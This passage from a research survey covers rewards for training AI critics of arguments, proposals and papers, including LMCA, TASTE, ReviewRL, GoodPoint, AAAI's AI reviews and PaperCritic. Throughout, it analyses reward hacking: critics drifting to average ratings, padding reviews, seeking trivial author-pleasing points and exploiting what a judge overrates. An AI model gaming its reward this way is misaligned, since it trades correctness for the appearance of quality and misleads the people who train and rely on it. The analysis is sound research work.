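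Training could also have taught Qwen to recognise a chatbot's style and mark it down whatever the argument, since this would reduce the judge's error if most model-written critiques in the data are weak. To test this, the researchers ran the judge on reworded critiques. Its ratings hardly changed, and it kept its advantage over the untrained model. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed. The trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits, though in the twelve-pass run the Mandarin error fell from 0.098 to 0.055, almost as low as the English error.

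This makes it unlikely that the judge relies on particular words or phrases. It could still rely on features that rewording doesn't change, such as a critique's vagueness or the number of points it makes. The test would be more convincing without model-written critiques. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 747 human-written LMCA critiques to test a different model, and testing the judge on the same set would show how much of its gain remains when there is no chatbot style to recognise.

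### Using the judge as a reward

The judge has some qualities of a good reward model. It is inexpensive to run, and its ratings are fine-grained enough that several critiques of the same position will seldom tie, so GRPO nearly always has a training signal.

But the researchers haven't yet trained a critic with this judge, and they expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. All the test critiques were written before the judge existed, whereas a critic in training would write new ones and keep adjusting them towards whatever the judge overrates, as happened with Ye and Benton's weak grader. The judge looks good enough to pick the best of a few critiques, but not to be the only reward in a long training run.

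LMCA's way of collecting data suggests a remedy. The trainer could pause periodically, ask an expert to rate the critiques the judge scores highest, and retrain the judge on those ratings. At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 100 short critiques would take 8 to 25 hours. The expert shouldn't always be the same person. Cooper supplied most of LMCA's ratings, so a critic trained with a judge that reproduced them perfectly would learn to write critiques that Cooper rates highly.

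Cooper and colleagues also describe a judge that needs no training. They show a model the rubric and the existing rated critiques of a position, then ask it to rate a new critique of the same position. They call the ratings fairly accurate, but a trainer can use this method only on positions that already have several expert-rated critiques.

### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is also an argument, since it claims that a study is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test doesn't cover. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split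 into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

The test has 92 comparisons between 50 of these proposals. The correct answer to each comparison is the preference of one researcher who, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores from the other pair, who hadn't taken part in that discussion. The scores matched the answers 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 comparisons for which someone in the other pair had scored both proposals, and about 70% without the four most frequent proposals.

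These figures measure agreement with a colleague on clear cases, because they exclude every comparison the researcher found close. One researcher supplied about 40% of the answers.

Claude Fable 5 did best among 19 models. It was right 60% of the time at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort, when it thinks only briefly before answering. The gain is only about 11 comparisons, but Fable 5 improved by the same amount when it scored each proposal separately. Claude Opus 5, the best model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, scored 51%, which is no better than guessing. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the ranking means little. Still, being good at judging philosophical arguments doesn't seem to be enough for this task. The scores are from August 2026 and don't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

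Some of the errors came from models focusing on how well a proposal answers its question, which, under the rubric, no one was supposed to do. The models often did this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of comparisons between proposals for different questions but only 31% of those for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the same-question comparisons, though there were only 18 such comparisons.

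The models also gave too little weight to novelty. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal was more novel. The models' answers matched the researchers' preferences moderately well but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences, which mostly followed their judgments of importance. Those judgments predicted the researchers' choices poorly. A trainer could therefore get more useful judgments from such a model by asking about each quality separately, as LMCA does, and fitting the weight of each quality to experts' choices.

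Showing the models examples of the researchers' scores helped some models but not others. Judging by their explanations, many were fitting their scores to the researcher instead of evaluating the proposal. One described a researcher as a "conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and listed the kinds of project that this researcher liked. A reward model trained on a few people's scores could easily do the same.

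TASTE also tests verdicts rather than criticisms. But the researchers wrote comments on the proposals, and a trainer could turn those comments into reference points.

Rewarding an AI for its critiques of proposals requires a decision about how to treat flaws that are easy to fix. Under TASTE's rubric, researchers were not supposed to penalise a proposal for using the wrong dataset, because the team can switch to another. LMCA's rubric gives a critique full credit for finding a loophole in a proposed method, even if the loophole is easy to close. Both rules are reasonable, because a fixable flaw is a poor reason to reject a plan, but the plan's author would want to hear about it before the work starts.

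### What discussion does to the ratings

The discussions may not explain TASTE's high agreement. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Guessing would match half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
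| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only among the judgements researchers felt strongly confident about. That nine-point gain comes from about 60 comparisons, so it could be chance. If it is real, discussion may have mainly taught people which of their opinions to trust. Requiring a gap of two points between the scores raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question and 79% for the rest.

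Conformity within a pair can't easily explain the gain. If one partner had given in to the other, the two would agree more with each other but no more with people outside the pair. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' scores from before the discussion, agreement was only 57%. So the partners seem to have learned something by talking that their earlier scores didn't contain.

LMCA's discussion is harder to interpret because the team measured agreement among the people who took part in it. But Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's. Rechecking alone moved them from 0.123 to 0.077 away from the group's final average, most of the way to the raters' final distance from it. Much of the agreement therefore seems to come from careful reading rather than pressure to conform.

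Whether discussion brings raters closer to the truth depends on what they disagree about. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. The other rater can correct both kinds of mistake. But 23% came from different expectations about facts that nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and another 21% from how much weight to give importance, novelty or feasibility. Raters can come to agree on these through discussion without either learning the answer.

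Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models couldn't. The team agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

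More time would reduce the misreadings, but not the mistakes that the whole group shares. All ten researchers came through two organisations in the same field, and if they all overrate a technique, the other pair will confirm the error. The only way to detect such an error is to carry out some of the proposals, including ones that the researchers rejected. Each proposal is meant to take one or two people about four months, with up to $15,000 a month for computing.

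## Rewarding resemblance to human reviews and approval by readers

It takes months to carry out a research proposal and find out whether its critics were right, and a trainer needs a reward much sooner. Two faster options don't require anyone to decide whether a flaw is real. One is to reward a critic for resembling human reviewers, since some conferences publish their reviews and scores. The other is to reward it for writing reviews that readers like.

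### Matching the human score

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a small open-weight model to review machine-learning papers and rate them from 1 to 10. Half of its reward comes from fixed rules, and the main one compares its rating with the human reviewers':

$$R_{\text{rating}} = e^{-(s-\hat{s})^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the average human rating, $\hat{s}$ is the critic's rating and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the reward falls as the gap between the two ratings grows. With $\sigma = 1$, the reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 for a rating one point off and 0.14 for a rating two points off. A format rule subtracts a penalty for each required part that the critic leaves out, such as the reasoning before the review. The total from the rules can't go below 0 or above 1.

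The other half of the reward comes from a judge, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. It compares the critic's review with a reference review of the same paper on criteria such as accuracy, detail and clarity, and must choose one of the two reviews. The critic gets 1 if its review is chosen and 0 otherwise. For many papers, the reference is a language model's summary of several human reviews.

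$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rules}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{judge}}$$

Most of the human averages in the training data lay between 5 and 6, so a critic can earn a high reward by rating every paper in that range. Suppose that eight papers in ten have an average of 5.5, one has a 3 and one has an 8. With $\sigma = 1$, a critic that always answers 5.5 earns an average rating reward of 0.81 without reading the papers. When Zeng and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, their critic behaved similarly and rated most papers around 6.

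They responded by training on fewer papers with middling ratings and more with very high or very low ones. If the three ratings in the example become equally common, always answering 5.5 earns only 0.36. Rebalancing helped but wasn't enough, so they also had the model imitate existing reviews and ratings before reinforcement learning. With both changes, its ratings covered the whole scale.

Reinforcement learning then raised the rank correlation between the critic's ratings and the human ones from 0.34 to 0.63. But Zeng and colleagues chose the 472 test papers to cover the rating scale evenly, so the test can't show whether the critic now gives extreme ratings too often.

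The rating reward did not improve the criticisms themselves. Another AI model scored the reviews' analytical depth at 3.99 out of 5 before reinforcement learning, 3.96 when Zeng and colleagues trained without the judge, and 4.18 when they trained with it.

### The right score for the wrong reason

In the version of the tutoring study with a lottery, the real flaw is that the analysis leaves out the pupils who dropped out. Suppose the human reviewers give the paper an average of 3 for this reason. One critic also gives it a 3, but objects to the control group instead. Another critic identifies the missing pupils but gives the paper a 5, because the authors could easily put them back into the analysis.

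If both reviews have the right format and $\sigma$ is 1, the mistaken critic gets 1 from the rules and the correct one gets 0.14. If the judge scores them equally, the mistaken critic's total reward is 0.43 higher. If only the correct critic beats the reference review, its total is only 0.07 higher.

The judge might detect the mistake, since its instructions mention factual accuracy. But it is a fairly small model with no list of the paper's flaws, and it has to weigh accuracy and five other criteria in a single choice. Its half of the reward is in effect for an AI reader's approval rather than for resemblance, because the critic earns it by writing a review that the judge prefers to the reference review.

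### How ProReviewer and REM-CTX differ

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trained a critic that reads a paper one section at a time and logs claims, open questions and notes. Every weakness in its final review must cite entries in that log. Its reward is similar to ReviewRL's, while *REM-CTX* uses no human ratings.

| What earns reward | ReviewRL | ProReviewer | REM-CTX |
|---|---|---|---|
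| A rating near the human average | Yes, on a bell curve | Yes, on a straight line | No |
| Correct form | All required parts present | All required parts present, no invalid actions | Reasoning written before the review |
| Content | An AI judge prefers the review to a reference | An AI judge's scores for technical depth and for pointing to specific parts of the paper | Classifiers' scores for eight aspects, plus word overlap with the paper |
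| Agreement with supplied notes | No | No | Yes, on figures and novelty |

ProReviewer's rating reward is lenient. It falls by 1/9 for each point of difference, so a rating that is off by 2.5 points still gets 0.72, compared with 0.04 on ReviewRL's bell curve with $\sigma = 1$. One baseline, a small Llama model not trained to review, scored 0.64 on this measure, although AI evaluators gave the content of its reviews only 0.06 to 0.13 out of 1.

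Much of what ProReviewer learned from reinforcement learning was how to format its reviews. The share in a valid format rose from 29.2% to 98.7%. Its average score across five measures rose by 0.38 for all reviews, but by only 0.15 for valid ones.

REM-CTX's classifiers estimate how fully a review covers aspects such as criticism, praise, methods and suggestions. A false criticism counts as much as a true one. Each aspect has the same weight, so a critic can offset a drop in criticism with an equal rise in praise. Criticism was the only aspect that declined during training.

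The reward for agreement measures the share of the critic's sentences on a topic, such as the paper's novelty, that are consistent with an AI-written note on that topic. A critic can earn the full reward with one sentence that restates the note. If the note is wrong, a critic loses reward for correcting it.

Fang and colleagues also tested how well several critics find errors, using three altered versions of each of 115 papers. Each version had one planted logical error, such as a conclusion that the result doesn't support. The table compares four critics built on the same small Qwen model. A rating match of 1 would mean the critic always gave the average human rating.

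| Critic | Training | Rating match | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Supervised | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | Supervised | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL (rebuilt by Fang and colleagues) | Supervised, then reinforcement | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | Supervised, then reinforcement | 0.88 | 27% |

CycleReviewer's ratings differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average and ProReviewer's by 1.1, but ProReviewer found over ten times as many planted errors. An AI judge decided whether a review had found the error, and a check against human labels showed that about one in eight of the finds it credited was wrong, so the smallest figures are rough. Still, a critic can clearly match human ratings fairly well while missing nearly every planted error.

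The rebuilt ReviewRL used the same reward functions as ProReviewer, so the reward doesn't explain the gap between them, but ProReviewer's log probably does. ProReviewer also recorded errors in its log that it left out of the final review, and no part of its reward is specifically for reporting them.

### Counting shared words

A trainer can also reward a critic for using the same words as a human review. The usual measure is ROUGE, a family of scores researchers designed to grade summaries. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the words the two reviews share. Dividing that count by the length of the human's review gives recall, dividing it by the length of the critic's gives precision, and the two combine into an F1 score.

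Suppose a human reviewer wrote, "The control group is not comparable because parents declined the tutoring." One critic writes the same sentence without the word "not". All ten of its words appear among the reviewer's eleven, so its F1 is 0.95, although it reverses the meaning. Another critic writes, "Families who refused lessons probably differ from those who accepted." This sentence makes the reviewer's point but shares no words with the original, so its F1 is 0. ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words in the same order, gives the same two scores.

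REM-CTX includes a related measure called METEOR, but compares the review with the paper itself. A critic can raise that score by repeating what the paper says. Matching points by meaning, as Kim and colleagues did with GPT-5.4, solves the problem of wording, but not that of mistakes and gaps in the human review. (The next section covers a head-to-head test of resemblance rewards against F1 on review points.)

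### Authors' replies as labels

At some conferences, authors answer their reviewers in public. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used these answers to label reviews of about 19,000 ICLR papers. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into separate points and labelled each one based on the authors' reply. A point counts as successful if it is both valid, meaning the authors agreed with it, and actionable, meaning they promised to revise the paper or to deal with the issue in future work.

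Mun and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to imitate the successful points. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely, without a separate reward model. In some pairs, the better set of criticisms had at least two more successful points than the worse set. In others, the worse set contained successful points that a language model had spoiled in one respect, for example by making them vague.

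The researchers tested the critic by training another model to predict how authors would reply. They also measured how many of the critic's points matched ones that several human reviewers had raised and the authors had accepted.

| Model | Predicted success with authors | Share of points matching the human consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| After imitation | 9.2% | 13.8% |
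| After DPO | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 13.0% |

DPO raised authors' predicted approval, but it also made the critic a third less likely to raise points that several reviewers had noticed. The second measure is harsh, since any other point counts as a miss, but a fall that large is still a bad sign. In a small study, 13 authors rated criticisms of their own papers and preferred the DPO version to the untrained model, but rated it below Gemini 3 Flash.

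The obvious objection is that authors want their paper accepted, and agreeing to a small request helps them. If a reviewer of the tutoring paper asks for the pupils' ages, the authors will readily add them. If the reviewer says that the control group leaves the main claim unsupported, the authors have a strong incentive to argue. The request then counts as a success and the serious criticism as a failure, so the critic may learn to ask for small additions. Counting promises of future work as successes makes this worse, because authors often make such promises to refuse a request politely.

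An author's agreement is still good evidence that a problem exists, as is an author's withdrawal of a paper. A trainer could use the criticisms that authors accept as positive examples and treat those they rebut as unknown, unless the authors cite a passage that settles the matter. This would keep the bad labels out, but the critic would still see too few serious criticisms.

### Favourable reviews and long ones

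*Peer reviews of peer reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2025) measured authors' bias at NeurIPS 2022. The researchers recruited 7,740 volunteers, including authors, reviewers and the meta-reviewers who oversee them, to score reviews from 1 to 7. To isolate the bias, they looked for cases where an author had scored both a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same paper. They kept only pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length and people other than the paper's authors had scored them within a point of each other.

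In the remaining 418 pairs, authors scored the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. They also found it better supported by evidence and more constructive. The other groups showed no such strong trend. A critic trained on authors' scores would therefore learn to recommend acceptance. Hiding the recommendation would help somewhat, but authors can usually tell from the text what a reviewer thinks.

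Goldberg and colleagues also ran a randomized trial on length. They padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, for example by copying in the paper's abstract or repeating the summary in other sections. They then randomly gave 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper, either the original or the padded version.

The original reviews scored 3.73 on average and the padded versions 4.29. Coverage scores rose the most, by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. Padding raised the scores meta-reviewers gave by less than those ordinary reviewers gave (0.39 points, compared with 0.58), but the group of meta-reviewers was small.

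The bonus is large compared with the real differences in quality between reviews. In the team's statistical model of the scores, review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, and tripling a review's length raised its score by nearly three-quarters of that. Padding a review is also much easier for a critic than finding another flaw.

The scores were noisy as well. When two people ranked the same two reviews and neither called a tie, they disagreed about 30% of the time, where chance would give 50%. More ratings would average out this noise, but not the shared preference for length. The volunteers knew they were in an experiment and their scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they otherwise would. The same is probably true of most people who rate text for AI training.

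### One AI review for every paper

The largest test of what readers think of AI reviews took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system looked separately for five kinds of weakness, drafted a review, then criticised and revised its draft. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 per paper, and gave no scores or recommendations.

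Authors and committee members returned 5,834 survey responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human ones. They answered on a scale from -2 to 2. The table shows the largest advantages of the AI reviews and all three of their disadvantages.

| Quality | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raises points the reader hadn't considered | 0.61 better |
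| Suggests improvements to presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggests improvements to research design | 0.49 better |
| Is thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

About 54% of respondents found the AI review useful and 20% did not. Nearly half of the committee members thought it had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and a similar share thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Other complaints included nitpicking and excessive length.

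Readers thought the AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more errors of their own. A single approval score would have hidden this. A trainer who relies on readers should ask them about false and trivial points separately, though on most papers readers won't check every point before answering.

The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were AI-written, so both enthusiasm and hostility towards AI could have affected their answers. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI never recommended rejecting their papers.

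Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 64% of them, while the same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, finding 45%. The part of the system that looked for those errors had found 53%, but the final review left some of them out. This fits the readers' complaint about significance.

### AI reviews against paid human reviews

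*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used much better human reviews than a conference normally gets. The 134 reviews of 124 papers came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve drafts before submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt written for AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5 was the judge, so that the reviewer and judge came from different companies. It preferred the AI review in every pair.

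According to Times Higher Education, the three former editors who preferred the AI review 87% of the time saw only ten pairs of reviews. If each editor judged all ten, they preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the margin of error would run from about 70% to 95%, and the real uncertainty is greater because they covered so few papers. The editors very probably did prefer the AI reviews, but the exact figure is unreliable.

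Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite one of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria.

### What a preference shows about correctness

King and Worthington had the AI judge make its overall ranking from the reviews alone. A judge that hasn't seen the paper can tell whether a review is specific, organised and plausible, but not whether it is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality paper for ignoring a bias that the paper had corrected for. That objection would look excellent to a judge that couldn't check it against the paper.

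Musgrave, a political scientist who replied to the study in a newsletter, argues that the judges were therefore comparing the form of the reviews instead of their scholarship. Musgrave also objects that a rubric rewards reviewers for listing every small problem, while the best human reviewers concentrate on the few that matter. This fits the complaints at AAAI. King and Worthington did test whether AI judges prefer AI prose, by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, so Musgrave is wrong that the study has no such test. But rewriting can't add the extra points that make a review look thorough, so it only partly answers the objection about form.

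Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from other researchers. A language model generated the qualities on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against a list written by people. The editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Erz still thinks AI reviews are excellent and uses them before submitting papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a "limited demonstration" that AI can help authors improve papers, and would leave publication decisions to editors.

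King and Worthington also checked the claims in each review against the manuscript, and this check, rather than the preferences, is the study's best evidence on correctness. They found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and the rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite. The best human reviewer of each paper was correct more often than any of the three AI reviewers, and the AAAI respondents also thought that AI reviews contained more errors. King and Worthington used a newer model, which may explain the difference. Their check was also narrower, because comparing a criticism with the manuscript can't show whether the reviewer misunderstood the norms of the paper's field, as GPT-5.2 did with the CERN paper. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study worked in the relevant subfields and could catch such mistakes.

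If AI reviews now beat human ones every time, a reward like ReviewRL's also stops working. Every review the critic writes would beat the human reference and get the same reward of 1, so GRPO would provide no training signal. The trainer would have to compare the critic's reviews of a paper with each other. Those would all be fluent and thorough, and the differences that matter would be which flaws they report and whether those flaws are real. Readers can't judge that from the reviews alone, and training would teach the critic what persuades them.

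## Scoring each criticism for correctness, importance and coverage

A trainer can avoid rewarding mere persuasiveness by checking a review's criticisms one at a time. To train PaperCritic, Ryu and colleagues check whether each criticism is correct and important, then count how many of the paper's known flaws the review covers. This requires a large collection of good and bad criticisms, so they first built PaperSound-23K.

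### How the criticisms got their labels

The team sampled about 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2023 and collected their human reviews. They had GPT-5.2 write more reviews to cover concerns the human reviewers might have missed. GPT-5.2 also split the human reviews into separate points and listed three to six main claims per paper, with the evidence for each. The team then discarded points that didn't affect whether the paper's claims hold up, such as complaints about wording. They also discarded points that cite other work, so the critic gets little training in comparing a paper with earlier research.

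GPT-5.4 labelled the 23,215 points that remained. To judge soundness, it listed each point's premises and checked them against the paper, or against general knowledge of the field if the paper didn't settle them. A point scores 2, and counts as sound, only if all its premises are true. It scores 0 if any premise is clearly false, and 1 if none is clearly false but at least one is impossible to judge.

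Suppose a reviewer of the tutoring paper writes that the control group is bad because those pupils' parents declined the tutoring, and that the paper never compares the families' incomes. If the paper contains a table of incomes, the whole criticism scores 0, even though the objection to the control group is right.

To judge substantiveness, GPT-5.4 picks the main claim that the point threatens most. It then rates, on scales from 0 to 3, how directly the point bears on that claim and how much damage the point would do if true. A point counts as substantive if it scores at least 2 on both scales.

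GPT-5.4 labelled 45% of the points not sound, including the 19.1% of the dataset that it couldn't judge. About 95% of the sound points were relevant enough to a main claim to count as substantive, but only about half would damage that claim enough. In practice, whether a sound point counts as substantive depends almost entirely on the damage rating.

The idea of judging a criticism by its premises comes from *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared how 15 graduate students and AI models rated 657 points from ICLR reviews. Models and students agreed far more when they judged each premise of an argument separately than when they judged the argument as a whole.

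### How far to trust the labels

Three PhD students independently labelled 226 of the points, from seven papers. The table shows how strongly their scores correlated with GPT-5.4's and with each other's, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| What they judged | GPT-5.4 and a student | Two students |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| Relevance to a main claim | 0.611 | 0.606 |
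| Damage to that claim | 0.563 | 0.557 |
| Sound and substantive, yes or no | 0.624 | 0.597 |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, but that still leaves a lot of disagreement. If two raters each call 27% of points good and their ratings have a correlation of 0.6, the second rater will call only about 71% of the first rater's good points good.

A correlation also can't show whether GPT-5.4 is stricter than people, because a rater who marks everything down can still put the points in the same order. There are signs that it is. The students in *ReviewScore* judged 15.2% of weaknesses and 26.4% of questions to be misinformed, which comes to about 18% of all the points. GPT-5.4 found a clearly false premise in 25.9% of its points. The two sets of points and the rules for judging them differ, so this is only a rough comparison. But if GPT-5.4 is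 too strict, a critic trained on its labels will learn to leave out correct criticisms. (Most of the points it labelled good also came from GPT-5.2, a model from the same company.)

A larger test gives more reason for caution. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 review comments that experts had checked for factual errors about the paper under review. It gave GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one that labelled PaperSound-23K, the paper and one comment at a time, and asked how likely the comment was to be correct. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong comment a lower score than a correct one between 63% and 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

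The figure was 67% on machine-learning reviews. It rose only to 69%, a difference that could be chance, when GPT-5.5 split each comment into premises and a cheaper model checked them. Mistakes by the experts explain some of these low figures. Annotators examined a sample of errors that the premise-checking system had missed in reviews of language-processing papers, and traced 40% of the misses to questionable labels. So a model can match people's level of agreement on soundness and still be fairly bad at detecting false criticisms, partly because people are unreliable at it too.

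### From labels to a reward

Let $Y$ be the critic's review and $R^\star$ the list of reference points for the paper, which are the points labelled sound and substantive. $Q(y)$ is 1 if review point $y$ is sound and substantive and 0 otherwise. $M(y, r)$ is 1 if $y$ makes the same criticism as reference point $r$ and is at least as specific. Then

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} Q(y), \qquad \text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|R^\star|}\sum_{r \in R^\star} \max_{y \in Y} M(y, r)$$

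and the reward for the whole review is the F1 score of the two.

Because the second formula takes a maximum, each reference point counts once, however many of the critic's points match it. The specificity rule stops the critic from covering the whole list with remarks like "the experiments are weak".

Training involves scoring more than 10,000 reviews of about eight points each. Smaller models do this instead of GPT-5.4.

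| Part of the reward | What the model decides | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness (precision) | Whether all of the point's premises are true | Qwen3-4B, trained to copy GPT-5.4's judgements |
| Substantiveness (precision) | Which main claim the point threatens, and how badly | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without further training |
| Matching (recall) | Which reference points it covers | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, without further training |

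Soundness was the hardest part of the scoring to transfer from GPT-5.4 to another model. On held-out points, the small Qwen model's soundness scores had a correlation of -0.06 with GPT-5.4's, which made them useless, and the larger model's reached only 0.24. Training on about 16,000 of GPT-5.4's judgements raised the small model's correlation to 0.41. More than half of those judgements were about points written by early versions of the critic, so the reward model was trained on the kind of text it would have to score.

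A correlation of 0.41 is still low, and GPT-5.4 is an imperfect stand-in for a person. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the reward model's soundness scores should correlate at only about 0.27 with a student's (0.41 × 0.65). Training can still work with such a noisy signal because errors that favour no particular kind of criticism average out over thousands of reviews, but the critic will learn any bias towards one kind.

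### Three critics and six known flaws

Suppose a paper has six reference points, about the average for the test papers in PaperSound-23K. Critic A makes two points, both good, and one of them matches a reference point. Critic B makes eight, of which four are good and match four reference points. Critic C makes twenty, of which five are good and match five reference points.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | Plain average of the two |
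|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Training on F1 would therefore favour reviews like B's, while a plain average would score A and B the same.

A good point that isn't on the list, like critic A's second one, earns some credit, but less than one that is. Adding one more point would change critic B's F1 from 0.57 to 0.67 if the point is good and on the list, 0.61 if it is good but not on the list, and 0.53 if it is bad.

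*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares F1 with a plain average as the reward for training a model to answer medical questions. The plain average moved the model towards critic A. It ended up slightly more precise than with F1 (55.3% against 53.2%) but covered less of what a good answer should contain (26.2% against 32.5%). Rewarding coverage alone moved the model towards critic C. Its precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and its answers became nearly four times as long.

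### The F1 reward against its rivals

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to imitate the good reference points. They then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions of the resulting model, with the same settings but different rewards. The first reward was for winning a comparison with human-written points, as judged by an AI model. The second was for word overlap with the reference points, measured by ROUGE. The third was F1.

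GPT-5.4 graded the results on 100 test papers, counting only the first eight points of each review. The F1 column averages the F1 scores of individual papers, so it is lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 11.3% | 29.6% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 23.0% | 25.6% | 16.6% |
| After the preference or similarity reward | About 25% | 34% to 35% | 23.7% for each |
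| After the F1 reward (PaperCritic) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |

PaperCritic was always likely to beat versions trained for something else, because the test measures the same thing as its F1 reward. The size of the gap is still informative, particularly for the similarity reward. That reward used the same good points for reference as PaperCritic's matcher, yet precision barely improved on imitation, because comparing words lost most of the information in the labels.

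PaperCritic's lead over the general-purpose models is less certain. It was trained on labels from GPT-5.4, which was also the grader, and the other models were not. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader, PaperCritic still scored 44.4%, compared with 33.3% for DeepSeek and 33.1% for Opus 5, although GPT-5.4 had still chosen the reference points. Changing the grader also lowered Opus 5's recall from 73.8% to 54.2%, so the number of known flaws a critic is credited with finding depends heavily on which model does the matching.

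With GPT-5.4 as grader, PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek was 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from -0.8 to 12.6, so there may be no real difference. The lead over Opus 5 was 6.0 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.8. These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test papers. The team reports a single training run for each reward, and another run could have produced a better or worse critic. The comparison also leaves out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

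A larger critic trained with the same reward did worse. When the team repeated the training with Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters, its F1 reached only 34.9%. They suggest that the larger model was a poorer starting point, or that they hadn't tuned its training settings enough. Its F1 before training was 4.2%, compared with 11.2% for the smaller model, which fits the first explanation.

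The only human test of the finished critic involved just seven experts. Each read two anonymous reviews of one paper, one by PaperCritic and one by DeepSeek, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the experts had chosen at random, at least five would have picked PaperCritic about 23% of the time. The experts also picked the five best points from each pair of reviews, and 19 of the 35 were PaperCritic's. That is close to an even split, so it is still unknown whether people find its criticisms better than a leading model's.

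### Papers, code and contracts it wasn't trained on

The team then tested PaperCritic on four kinds of material that differ from its training papers: 50 papers from PeerReview Bench, the test built on *Nature*-family papers; proposed changes to software; legal contracts with planted conflicts; and stories deliberately made worse. For the stories, the score is the share in which the critic identified the biggest problem.

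| Material | Before training | After imitation | PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*-family papers (F1) | 22.7% | 26.8% | 58.7% |
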